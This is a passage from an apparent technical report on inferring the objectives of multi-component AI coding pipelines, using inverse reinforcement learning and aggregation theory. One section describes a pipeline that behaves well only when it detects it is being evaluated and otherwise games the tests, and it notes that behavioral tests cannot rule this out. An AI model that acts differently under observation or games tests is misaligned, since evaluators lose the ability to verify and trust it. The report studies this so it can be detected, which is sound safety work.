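Maximum causal entropy IRL allows for mistakes by the agent. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of IRL. It assumes that the agent maximizes its total reward plus a bonus for randomizing between actions. Better actions are then more likely, but every action has some probability, so a mistake is evidence against a candidate reward but doesn't rule it out. MEG models competence in a similar way, but it scores a proposed objective instead of searching for one.

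Three equations define the model:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)]

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from the next state, s′. V is the value of being in a state, a softened maximum of Q over the available actions. The last line turns these values into probabilities. Without discounting, the log-likelihood of a recorded run is the sum of Q − V over its steps, plus terms that don't depend on the reward.

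To fit the reward, the observer usually writes it as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of attempts made and the number of tests passed:

1. Guess a weight for each feature.
2. Solve the equations to find the policy those weights imply.
3. Compare the average amount of each feature under that policy with the amount in the log, and raise the weights of features that the log has more of.
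4. Repeat until the averages match.

Gleave and Toyer show that for weighted sums this procedure also maximizes the likelihood.

Suppose a repair agent works on a hard class of bug, where each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4. Before each attempt, the agent either tries or gives up. Its log covers 1,000 bug reports and contains 1,960 attempts and 216 decisions to give up, so it chose to try about 90% of the time. If giving up is worth 0, there is no discounting, and an attempt earns m on average, then

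Q(try) = m + 0.6V, where V = ln(1 + exp Q(try))

because 60% of attempts fail and return the agent to the same choice. To match the log, Q(try) must be ln(1,960/216), or 2.21. That makes V equal to 2.31 and m equal to 2.21 − 0.6 × 2.31, or about 0.82.

The word "causal" matters when outcomes are partly random. An earlier version, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, makes the probability of a whole run increase with its total reward. When outcomes are random, that formula implies that the agent can make good luck more likely, so the fitted agent takes risks that a sensible one would avoid. The causal version counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, given what it knew at the time.

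### Rewards that fit the same behavior

Even unlimited data may not narrow the answer to one reward, because different rewards can produce the same behavior. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to a reward leave behavior the same.

One such change, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. Ignoring the discount, suppose Φ is 2 when the pipeline has reproduced a bug and 0 otherwise. The pipeline then gains 2 by reproducing the bug and loses 2 when it moves on, whatever it does next. An observer who fitted this reward might report that reproducing bugs is part of the pipeline's objective, but the pipeline would behave the same without the extra terms. Potential shaping preserves the best policy in every environment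 with the same discount factor, so it doesn't make predictions less accurate.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change which policy is best if the task never ends. If the agent can end the task, a constant bonus for each step can change its behavior by giving it a reason to keep going. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes which policy is best. In the noisy model, however, scaling rewards up makes choices less random, so an observer who doesn't know the noise level can't tell strong preferences from low noise.

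Another change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. The repair agent's log determines only that an attempt earns 0.82 on average. If a success earns R and every attempt carries a penalty of c, any pair with 0.4R − c = 0.82 fits. An agent that gains 2.05 from a success and has no penalty for attempts would behave exactly like one that gains 5 from a success and loses 1.18 on every attempt.

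These two agents behave differently once the bugs become harder. If only 20% of attempts succeed, the first agent still tries about 92% of the time, while the second tries about 67%. The average reward for an attempt is now 0.82 − 0.2R, which could be any number because the old log doesn't determine R. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones, the old behavior puts no constraint on the average reward of an action.

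Their theorem requires that the reward can depend on an action's result, and this freedom disappears if it depends only on the state and the action. But "the software works" is an objective about results, so an observer who ascribes it to a pipeline can't easily avoid the problem. A second log would help. In the example, a log from bugs with a different success rate would give a second equation for R and c. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining environments for this reason.

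States that the agent never visits cause a third ambiguity. If a log comes from an optimal policy, the rewards in unvisited states can be almost anything, as long as they don't make going there the better choice. A noisy agent eventually tries everything it can reach, so with unlimited data only the rewards for unreachable steps remain undetermined, but real logs are finite. The ambiguity between W and T is of this kind, because ordinary bug reports never take the repair pipeline to a state where the tests pass and the software is still broken.

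The rewards that haven't been ruled out all imply the same behavior for the same system in the same environment, so the ambiguity among them matters mainly when the environment is about to change, which is the usual reason for wanting to know the objective.

### The agent and its mirror image

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward R paired with a planner p. Their "planner" is the agent's whole decision procedure, which takes a reward and returns a policy. "Decision procedure" is a clearer name here, because this report uses "planner" for a single component. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

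Any reward fits any policy under some decision procedure, because the procedure can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy. The table lists four pairs of a reward and a decision procedure that fit a pipeline that always makes the correct repair, with each pair's prediction for a kind of bug that the observed policy doesn't cover.

| Decision procedure | Reward | Prediction for a new kind of bug |
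|---|---|---|
| Take the best action | 1 if the software works | Correct repair |
| Take the worst action | −1 if the software works | Correct repair |
| Follow the observed policy, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | None |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the observed policy does | None |

The second row is the first with both signs reversed. It describes an agent that wants broken software but is so irrational that it always does the opposite of what would achieve that goal.

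Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't eliminate the last three rows, even though they seem contrived. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that fits can be used to compute the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into the third or fourth row. The shortest programs for those rows are therefore never much longer than the one for the simplest pair that fits. Reversing two signs also takes only a few characters, so the mirror image is about as simple as the original. The result holds in any programming language where basic operations like finding a maximum or changing a sign are short, although someone could design a language in which the favored pair is shortest.

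They also argue that for people, the sensible explanation is longer than the contrived ones. It would have to include the exact size of every human bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number seems to distort what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is weaker for a pipeline, since "it wants working software and makes at most three attempts" is short. But the short explanation still does not rule out its mirror image.

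Watching the agent in more environments doesn't rule out the mirror image, because the two agents do the same thing in all of them. The mirror image is therefore harmless if the observer only wants to predict behavior. The last two rows, by contrast, are useless for prediction, so an observer who cares about new situations already has a reason to drop them. The mirror image becomes dangerous when someone uses its reward without its decision procedure, for example by training a new, more competent system on that reward. A system that competently pursued the second row's reward would break software.

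### What the code, prompts and logs add

Nobody can read a person's decision procedure, but an engineer can read much of a pipeline's. This is relevant because of how Armstrong and Mindermann diagnose the problem. The probability that an agent with reward R follows policy π is

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

which has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior probability of each decision procedure. For people, they expect this to come from "normative assumptions" about which behavior counts as roughly rational. For a pipeline, part of it can come from the source code. If the joining code scores five plans and runs the one with the highest score, the pipeline maximizes that score. To defend the mirror image, an observer would need to find a step that picks the lowest score, and the code contains no such step.

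This reply is consistent with the theorem, because reading the code supplies the necessary information that observing behavior can't. The reply works better for the code than for the model calls. A language model produces the scores, and the joining code doesn't show whether they track working software, passing tests or a confident tone. The prompts record what someone told the model to pursue, which may differ from what it does pursue. Logs of a model's reasoning have the same weakness, since a model can write that it should do something and then not do it.

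A decision procedure, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, has to specify what the agent would do under every reward, including ones it doesn't have. Another advantage for engineers is that they can test this by replacing a pipeline's request, which nobody can do with a person's preferences. Suppose an engineer asks the repair pipeline to put a harmless bug into the invoicing program, as an exercise for new staff, and changes nothing else. If the pipeline produces the bug, the request is acting much like the reward input to a general procedure. If the critic's prompt still requires passing tests, the critic will send every such change back. The request would then be only one of the texts that determine what the pipeline does, and "the reward" would not correspond to any single one of them.

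### When several parts produce the choices

Arora and Doshi (2021) observe in a survey that IRL methods mostly ascribe a single Markov decision process to the observed agent. Together with the noise model, this treats whatever is observed as one agent whose mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such models are always wrong to some degree for people, so the important question is whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the reward. They cite experiments in which wrong models of choice led to large errors that shrank as the models improved.

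The mistakes a pipeline releases depend on which ones its components catch. On the invoicing bug, the planner proposes the correct repair 80% of the time, and the critic raises the odds among releases to 76 to 1. In the noisy model, the correct repair is therefore worth ln 76, or 4.33, more than the useless one. Suppose the pipeline also repairs page layouts, which have no tests, and the critic approves every layout change. The planner is just as good at layouts, so the odds among releases are 4 to 1, and the correct repair seems to be worth only 1.39 more. Someone using IRL would conclude that the pipeline cares about a third as much about layouts as about invoices. If an engineer adds a layout test that the critic can use, this apparent preference will disappear, although the planner's aims have not changed.

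A limit on retries causes a more serious error. Suppose the repair pipeline works on the hard bugs from the earlier example, where each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4. Its code tries again after each failure and stops after the third. In 1,000 bug reports the pipeline will make, on average, 1,000 first attempts, 600 second attempts and 360 third attempts, and it will stop without a repair 216 times (0.6³ = 0.216). The repair agent's log has the same totals, with 1,960 attempts and 216 decisions to stop. IRL therefore infers the same reward of 0.82 per attempt, even though no component of this pipeline decides whether to continue.

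A rational agent with a fixed reward would have no reason to act this way. After each failure it faces the same odds, the same cost and the same possible gain. If another attempt was worth making after the second failure, it is also worth making after the third. An agent that took its failures as evidence of an unusually difficult bug could reasonably stop, but here the odds are 0.4 every time. That leaves an observer who insists on a single optimizer with a few options:

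- **Indifference.** If another attempt is worth exactly as much as stopping, an optimal agent may stop at any point. This allows the pipeline to stop after three failures but gives no reason to expect it.
- **Noise.** The fitted agent tries 90% of the time at every stage. It matches the log's totals, because the fitting procedure makes the averages match, but the timing is wrong. It would abandon 10% of reports before the first attempt and make a fourth attempt on 14% of them. The real pipeline does neither.
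- **A reward that depends on history.** If the state includes the number of failures so far, a large penalty for a fourth attempt fits the log perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their setting allows states to include the whole history. But this reward was written to fit the log, much like the tailor-made utility function.

Suppose the engineer raises the limit to ten attempts. The table shows how many bug reports would end without a repair according to each account.

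| Account | Limit of three | Limit of ten |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy optimizer | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| An optimizer that dislikes fourth attempts | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| It tries until it succeeds or the code stops it | 21.6% | 0.6% |

Only the last account is right. It is compatible with "it wants the software to work" if the observer treats the limit as a restriction on what the pipeline can do rather than part of what it wants. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work showing that a mistake about which options an agent had can sometimes ruin the inference completely. Here, an observer could avoid that mistake by reading one line of code. If the decision to stop came from a model call, there would be no such line, and the observer would have to vary the limit in the prompt or the number of failures in the history to find out what the decision depended on.

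### Several intentions, or one that many agents share

One response is to let IRL infer more than one reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (2011), Babes and colleagues assume that each recorded run comes from one of several intentions, but that the runs aren't labeled by intention. Their method guesses a reward for each intention, estimates the probability that each run came from each intention, refits the rewards using those probabilities as weights, and repeats the last two steps. Applied to the bug reports above, it might separate invoice repairs from layout repairs. But it would still attribute the difference to two sets of preferences, when the cause is a missing test.

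Later methods let the intention change during a run. This suits a log in which a planner and an executor take turns, though a pipeline's log usually names the component behind each step, so the switches may not need to be inferred. Each extra intention also makes it easier to fit any log, which is why Orseau and colleagues penalized changes of goal in their agent test. An observer could explain the retry limit by saying that the pipeline wants a repair until the third failure and then wants to stop. This explanation would fit the log perfectly but fail in the same way when the limit changed.

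Other methods keep a single reward but allow for several flawed demonstrators. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. It keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit, so adding demonstrators can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which maximum entropy IRL keeps a fixed error however close the demonstrations come to the best behavior. This happens because fitting by likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even when an optimal agent wouldn't do it.

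An engineer could treat several versions of a pipeline, each with a different planner, as the demonstrators. The differences between versions would help narrow down an objective they supposedly share, but they couldn't show that the versions share one, because a constant reward fits any behavior and so at least one candidate always remains. To test for a shared objective, the engineer would first have to exclude such rewards by a stated rule, and would also need defensible limits for each version.

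*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Swarm Systems* (Šošić et al., 2017) infers one reward shared by every member of a large group of identical agents. Because the members are interchangeable, they have the same value function, which reduces the problem to single-agent IRL. In two simulated systems, the inferred reward was enough to reproduce the movement of the whole group. The reward belongs to each member and depends on what that member can observe locally, so a flock can move in a recognizable pattern without IRL ascribing any objective to the flock. This approach might suit hundreds of identical workers on a coding project, but it assumes that the agents are interchangeable, and a planner, an executor and a critic are not.

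### Keeping a distribution over objectives

Text generation by a single model call fits the IRL framework well. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe it as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the next state is the longer text. The reward is the only missing part, and it has to come from data.

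Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use a simpler version in which the prompt is the state and the whole reply is one action. Instead of choosing a single reward, they estimate a probability distribution over rewards. They first trained several small language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true objective. For each prompt, they paired a reply from the trained model with one from the original model. They assumed that a reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, and that the chance of preferring one reply to another rises with the difference in reward:

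P(trained reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × difference in reward))

where α sets how strongly the reward affects the preference. Starting from a broad prior over the weights, they updated the distribution in five rounds, each with new pairs.

For a model with a billion parameters, the average inferred reward was higher for the trained model's reply in about 75% of pairs. The distribution became far narrower over the five rounds, but the figure was already 76% after one round, so a narrower distribution isn't evidence of a more accurate reward by this measure. The later rounds did help when Bou and colleagues used the inferred reward to train the original model. With the first round's reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", whereas later rewards led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the real classifier did.

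An observer can also use the distribution to detect when a reward may not apply. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked whether their method was less certain about the resulting replies. When they compared a reply to a prompt with the keywords against a reply to a prompt without them, the method was less certain about the former in 86 to 88% of cases. A toxicity classifier's score distinguished the two in only 55 to 58% of cases, not much better than chance. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between uncertainty about the reward and distance from the training data, but a high correlation is largely to be expected, because in a model that sums weighted features, uncertainty grows almost automatically as the features become more extreme.

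The audit covers single replies from a single model, and the researchers had trained the true objective into that model. A pipeline's rounds, tools and retries don't fit a one-step model, but keeping a distribution over objectives is still useful. For the repair pipeline, ordinary bug reports would leave W, T and C about equally probable. When a bug arrives that the tests don't detect, a repair is preferable under W but not under T. The observer can see from this disagreement that the log can't support a confident prediction, which a single best-fitting objective would have hidden.

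### Systems that can tell when they are being tested

Bou and colleagues' warning depends on unfamiliar inputs looking unfamiliar to the observer. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers systems that behave differently when something suggests they are being evaluated. The signal, such as an unusual prompt style or the regular structure of a benchmark, doesn't have to be reliable, as long as it carries some information about whether a test is under way.

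In this framework, a test verifies a hypothesis about a system's objective only if no other hypothesis predicts the same distribution of results. Suppose the repair pipeline fixes the software properly whenever a repository looks like an evaluation, and elsewhere does whatever makes the tests pass. During evaluation, it produces the same results as a pipeline whose objective is always working software. Santos-Grueiro proves that when policies can depend on signs of being evaluated, good behavior in a finite evaluation shows only that the system's objective is one of those that would produce good behavior in that evaluation. This holds whether the system exploits those signs strategically or failed to generalize from its training, because the two look identical during the test.

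This resembles the problem of unvisited states, but more testing helps less. An observer can usually design a new test to reach an unvisited state. Here the unvisited state is "not being tested", which no test that carries the signal can reach. Santos-Grueiro concludes that verification would need information beyond the system's inputs and outputs.

The theorem applies only when the signal is present, so an evaluator can try to remove the signal. Replaying real bug reports in the environment where they arose gives a pipeline less to detect than an artificial benchmark does. Without the signal, the ordinary ambiguities of IRL would remain, but new tests could again reduce them.

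A pipeline also provides information that a single model call doesn't, because an engineer can read and edit the messages between its components. The engineer can give the critic the same proposed change twice, once with signs of an evaluation and once without, and compare the verdicts. If only the planner's behavior changes, the engineer can check whether the plan includes those signs, since a critic that receives neither the original prompt nor any trace of it in the plan can't respond to them.

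## Combining components that differ in beliefs and aims

The components of a pipeline often have different information, and each acts on what it has received. This complicates ascribing an objective to the whole pipeline, because an objective predicts an action only when combined with beliefs. For example, someone who wants tea will go downstairs only if they think the kettle is there.

Suppose the repair pipeline's executor tries to apply a correction to the invoicing program and gets a disk-full error message. The joining code happens to cut that message when it shortens the executor's output for the planner. The planner receives only a report that the repair failed, so it proposes a different change to the code. The executor, which still has the message in its own history, deletes some temporary files and applies the new change. Both steps are compatible with "It wants the software to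 work." But an observer can predict the new plan only by assuming that the pipeline doesn't know the disk is full, and can predict the deletion only by assuming that it does.

A single person's choices can reveal beliefs and desires together. As Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, explains, someone who satisfies the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice acts as if maximizing

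Σₛ P(s) × U(a(s))

where P(s) is the probability they give to state s, and U(a(s)) is the utility of what action a leads to in that state. If the choices cover a rich enough range of actions, only one P fits, and only the scale and zero point of U remain open. Each component of a pipeline might have such a pair of beliefs and aims, but it doesn't follow that the pairs combine into one pair for the whole.

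### Three critics and one release

Yes-or-no judgments are simpler than probabilities, but combining them still causes problems. Suppose three critics review a change, and all accept that the pipeline should release it if and only if the tests are both adequate and passing. They may disagree about whether the tests pass because one test fails occasionally.

| | Tests adequate? | Tests pass? | Release? |
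|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Critic 2 | yes | no | no |
| Critic 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each critic is consistent, but majorities accept each of the two conditions and reject the release that follows from them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. The problem comes from legal scholarship, which uses the example of three judges deciding whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it.

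The pipeline sends the change back if the joining code counts votes on release, but releases it if the code counts votes on each condition and then applies the rule. With three conditions, the second method can even release a change that all three critics would have sent back. This happens when each critic rejects a different condition, so that every condition passes by two votes to one.

List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They require a group's judgments to be complete (it affirms each statement or its negation), consistent (it never affirms both) and deductively closed (it affirms whatever follows from the statements it affirms). They also place three conditions on the procedure:

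- **Universal domain.** It works for every combination of rational individual judgments.
- **Anonymity.** It doesn't matter which member holds which view.
- **Systematicity.** The votes on a statement settle the group's view of it, by the same rule for every statement.

No procedure meets all these requirements if the group has at least two members and judges two independent statements and their conjunction. The critics' votes prove this for a group of three. Two critics affirm that the tests are adequate, two affirm that they pass, and two affirm that these aren't both true. Anonymity and systematicity therefore force the group to accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness makes it affirm that the tests are adequate and pass, which contradicts its rejection of adequacy.

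List and Pettit conclude that groups can keep their judgments rational only by being less responsive to their members. In a later book, quoted in Butterfill's *Three strategies for shared intention* (2025), they hold that a collection of individuals is an agent if it forms and acts on a single, robustly rational set of attitudes. A pipeline could meet this standard if its code restores consistency. Its judgments would then sometimes differ from those of most of its components, so an observer would have to learn them from the procedure rather than by polling the components.

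Giving some questions priority can restore consistency, but the result depends on which questions come first. If the code takes the two conditions first, the pipeline concludes that it should release the change. If the code takes release first and adequacy second, the answers are no to release and yes to adequacy, so the pipeline must conclude that the tests fail, even though two of the three critics think they pass. List and Pettit find no independent way to identify which questions should come first. The pipeline's "belief" about its tests may therefore result from the order in which an engineer listed the questions.

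Requiring a large enough majority also prevents contradictions. With k statements to decide, counting a statement and its negation as one, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k is enough. For the three statements about adequacy, passing and release, that means more than two-thirds, so all three critics must agree. In the example they are not unanimous on any statement, so the rule ascribes no view to the pipeline on any of the three. The code still has to take some default action, such as returning the work, and the default explains that action better than any objective would.

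The dilemma also disappears if the critics can be placed in a single order where, for each statement, those who affirm it are all on one side of those who deny it. Suppose a strict critic rejects both conditions, a moderate one accepts only adequacy, and a lenient one accepts both. The majority's judgments then match the moderate critic's, which are consistent. Three copies of one model with different thresholds seem more likely to fit this pattern than a tester, a security reviewer and a designer.

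In many pipelines, though, one component makes the final decision. The repair pipeline's critic decides whether to release a change, and in Cursor's system a judge decides whether a project is complete. List and Pettit call this the authority strategy. It gives up anonymity but makes the group's judgments as consistent as the authority's. However, a component usually has final authority only on certain questions. If the critic approves a change because it considers the tests adequate, and the executor then reports to the user that they are inadequate, the pipeline's action and its statement express different judgments. The critic also chooses only among the changes that reach it, which is how a consistent planner and a consistent critic could produce a cycle of choices.

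### Adding up aims

Components with different aims are easier to combine if they agree about probabilities. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved an aggregation theorem with these premises:

1. Each member's preferences among risky options follow expected utility.
2. The group's preferences do too.
3. If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group.

Mongin (1994) gives the conclusion as

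u = Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ + b

In Harsanyi's theorem, the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities plus a constant. Harsanyi also gave stronger unanimity conditions that make all the weights positive. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) points out that the theorem assumes all members assign the same probabilities.

The third premise implies that the group's valuation of an option can depend only on how much utility each member expects from it. The other two imply that both the group and each member value an even gamble between two options at the midpoint of the options' values. For this to hold for every such gamble, the group's valuation must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant.

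Some common pipeline designs break the third premise. Rajasekaran's critic fails a round if any grade is below its threshold. Suppose separate components grade design and functionality out of ten, each component's utility is the grade it awards, and the threshold for both grades is five. One plan is certain to earn 5 for both. Another is equally likely to earn 10 for design and 0 for functionality, or the reverse. Each component is indifferent between the plans because its expected grade is 5 either way, but the first plan always passes and the second always fails. A weighted sum of the two components' utilities would wrongly predict that the pipeline is also indifferent.

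Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if a group violates the unanimity conditions by no more than some fixed amount, its utility function is within half that amount of a weighted sum. When the violation is small, an observer could therefore use the weighted sum as an approximation.

The theorem doesn't extend to members who also disagree about probabilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, assume that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values. They also assume that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and that it never chooses an option if there is another that every member prefers. They show that only a dictatorial way of combining beliefs, in which the group always adopts one particular member's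 probabilities, meets all these conditions.

Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result for a fixed set of members, without requiring a rule that works for every possible group. If the members' beliefs or aims are sufficiently independent of each other, a group that maximizes expected utility and respects unanimity must copy some member's beliefs or some member's aims. Under the strongest unanimity condition, no such group exists unless the members share either their beliefs or their aims. Exceptions occur when one member's beliefs or aims are a mixture of the others'.

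### Agreement for opposite reasons

For example, suppose a pipeline has two reviewers and makes any change that both approve. A proposed change would switch the invoicing program to a new library for checking customers' data. The security reviewer wants stricter checks and gives a probability of 0.9 that the new library is stricter. The usability reviewer wants looser checks and puts that probability at 0.1. Each reviewer values the switch at +1 if the checks change in the direction that reviewer wants and −1 if they don't, and values leaving the program alone at 0.

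- Security reviewer: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8
- Usability reviewer: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = +0.8

Both reviewers approve, so the pipeline makes the switch. An agent with their average beliefs and utilities would give a probability of 0.5 that the library is stricter and value the switch at 0 in either case, so it would have no reason to switch. If switching also lowers each reviewer's utility by 0.1, each reviewer still expects +0.7, but the averaged agent expects −0.1 and would leave the program alone. Modeling the pipeline as the averaged agent therefore mispredicts a choice on which every component agreed.

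Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, because the members agree on the choice but not on the reasons for it. The table shows the value of the switch under each combination of aims and beliefs, excluding the added cost.

| | Security reviewer's beliefs | Usability reviewer's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Security reviewer's aims | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Usability reviewer's aims | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Averaging beliefs and aims separately amounts to averaging all four values, although the two negative ones belong to reviewers that don't exist.

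The disagreement can be less neat than this. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* adapts an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa in which Alice's expected utility is 5.0 for the first option and 4.4 for the second, while Bob's is 6.9 and 4.1. Both prefer the first option, but an agent with their average beliefs and utilities prefers the second, because its expected utility is 4.45 for the first and 6 for the second.

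Unequal weights can correct one prediction but make another wrong. An agent that gives the security reviewer three-quarters of the weight, for both beliefs and aims, expects +0.2 from the switch, so it correctly predicts the switch. But the security reviewer might value a different change at +0.2 if the library is stricter and −1 if it is looser, while the usability reviewer values it at −0.2 and +1. The reviewers then expect +0.08 and +0.88, so both approve, but the weighted agent expects −0.08. For these two reviewers, a weighted agent agrees with every possible unanimous choice only if it takes one reviewer's beliefs unchanged and ranks outcomes as that reviewer does.

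Even an agent copied from one reviewer fails to match the pipeline's choices when the reviewers learn more. The usability reviewer objects if both learn that the library is stricter, and the security reviewer objects if both learn that it is looser, so the pipeline leaves the program unchanged either way. It makes the switch only while its reviewers are uncertain. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, by which an agent that would decline an option whichever way a question turned out should decline it before knowing the answer. An agent with a single set of beliefs and aims could behave this way only if it were indifferent between switching and not switching in every case, and then its choices could not be predicted from its objective.

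Agreement for different reasons is less harmful when beliefs are the same. Mongin imagines a country where everyone knows that a new bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and another wants only the second, but each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other. A sum of their utilities with positive weights correctly predicts that both groups will support the bridge. An observer would need to know the weights to predict what they would do if offered only one of the effects.

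### How pipeline designs deal with disagreement

Much of this literature is about what a society ought to do. Mongin argues that spurious unanimity gives an impartial observer no reason to endorse the choice, since the members' reasons conflict. This doesn't help predict what a pipeline will do if its code makes every change that both reviewers approve, because that code doesn't use their reasons, though an engineer can write code that does.

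Gilboa and colleagues weaken the unanimity condition. They require the group to follow its members' unanimous preference only when the members agree on the probabilities of each option's possible results. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when its beliefs and its utilities are both linear combinations of its members'. A pipeline works this way if its components return probabilities and scores instead of votes, and the code averages the probabilities, averages the scores, and picks the option with the highest expected score. It is then correct to describe the pipeline as a single agent with the averaged beliefs and utilities, because the engineer built it to choose that way. Such a pipeline would not switch libraries at a cost of 0.1, even though both reviewers would approve the switch.

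The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a different restriction, which Metschl discusses. A unanimous choice counts only if every member would still make it using any other member's probabilities. In the library example, all four values in the table would have to favor the switch. The averaged agent's valuation is an average of those values, so it agrees with every choice that passes Levi's test. An engineer could run the test by giving each reviewer the other's estimate and asking again, provided the reviewers use the estimates they receive.

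When new evidence arrives, updating averaged beliefs can give a different result from updating each person's beliefs and then averaging. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) imagines two men, here called A and B, who are considering a duel. A might be stronger, B might be stronger, or B might have a better weapon. A gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.1, and B gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.7, so the averages are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both men then learn that B doesn't have a better weapon. Updating the averages makes it 83% likely that A is stronger, but if each man updates first, the average is 72%. Given the men's average utilities, the duel is worth fighting at 83% but not at 72%.

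A geometric average avoids this. It multiplies the two probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives about 80% by either route. Dietrich proves that, under fairly weak conditions, a group can maximize expected utility and also update like one rational agent only if it adds up utilities and combines probabilities geometrically. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) also argue that group beliefs should update in the standard way, in their case for groups that share values but not opinions. Many pipelines are like these groups, because an engineer may give every component the same task but different logs.

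Another reply is to pool beliefs before acting, by having all the pipeline's components read a shared log or exchange findings before they vote. Harsanyi held that rational agents with the same information will have the same beliefs, though language models with different instructions may not. If the two reviewers agreed on a probability p that the library is stricter, their expected gains from the switch would be 2p − 1 and 1 − 2p, so one would object unless p were exactly a half. Pooling would replace the false agreement with an open conflict of aims, and the pipeline would need a rule for settling it. If that rule satisfied Harsanyi's premises, a weighted sum would describe the result.

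Pooling components' estimates can give a different result from pooling their evidence, because an estimate may not reveal the evidence behind it. Piccione and Rubinstein note in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* that people often fail to recognize that two weak signs of a rare event add up to strong evidence. Suppose a fault has a 1% chance of being present, and the planner and the executor each see an independent sign that multiplies the odds of a fault by ten. Each would estimate about 9%, so any average of their estimates is also about 9%, but a component that saw both signs would estimate about 50%.

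Mongin gives a more extreme case. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, replace it and tell nobody what they saw. If 10% of the balls are white, someone who has drawn a white ball assigns a 10% probability to the number of white balls drawn being even. If both report 10%, an observer who understands their reasoning can infer that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this kind of agreement "complementary ignorance" and notes that the condition used by Gilboa and colleagues still requires the group to accept it. In a pipeline, passing on the raw error messages along with the verdicts would help.

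The remaining reply is to let one component decide, as when a lead model reads reports from several others and chooses a plan. In a society this would be dictatorship, but components such as a planner and a critic have no claim to an equal say. The decisions then follow from one set of beliefs and aims, if the deciding component has a single set. However, the objective attributed to the whole system is then largely that component's objective, and it predicts only the decisions that the component controls. In the teams that Jiang and colleagues tested, for example, the critic could send a plan back at most twice.

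Butterfill describes how a group can have an aim of its own without a dictator. The members all ascribe the same preferences to the group, use them to rank combinations of everyone's actions, and each do their part in a top-ranked combination. The group can then act on a preference that none of its members holds. An engineer could attempt this by putting the same team objective in every component's prompt, with an instruction to serve it. But the components also need to agree about their situation. If only the executor has the information that the disk is full, the planner may choose its part of a combination that won't work.

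## When a causal model may replace several agents with one

Components can act as one agent even when their objectives differ, and sharing an objective doesn't guarantee that they will. An observer can check by building a detailed model of the system with all its components and a simple one with a single agent, then checking whether they predict the same results after an intervention. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns this idea into a formal test. Like Dennett, Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as an agent if treating it as one predicts its behavior, but they also require the predictions to hold when the system is changed.

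### Causal games

A causal model lists variables and gives each one a rule that sets its value from its parents, the variables that directly affect it, and some chance. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends such models to systems with several decision makers. A causal game contains chance variables, decisions and utilities. It does not fix the policy for each decision, because an agent chooses that policy.

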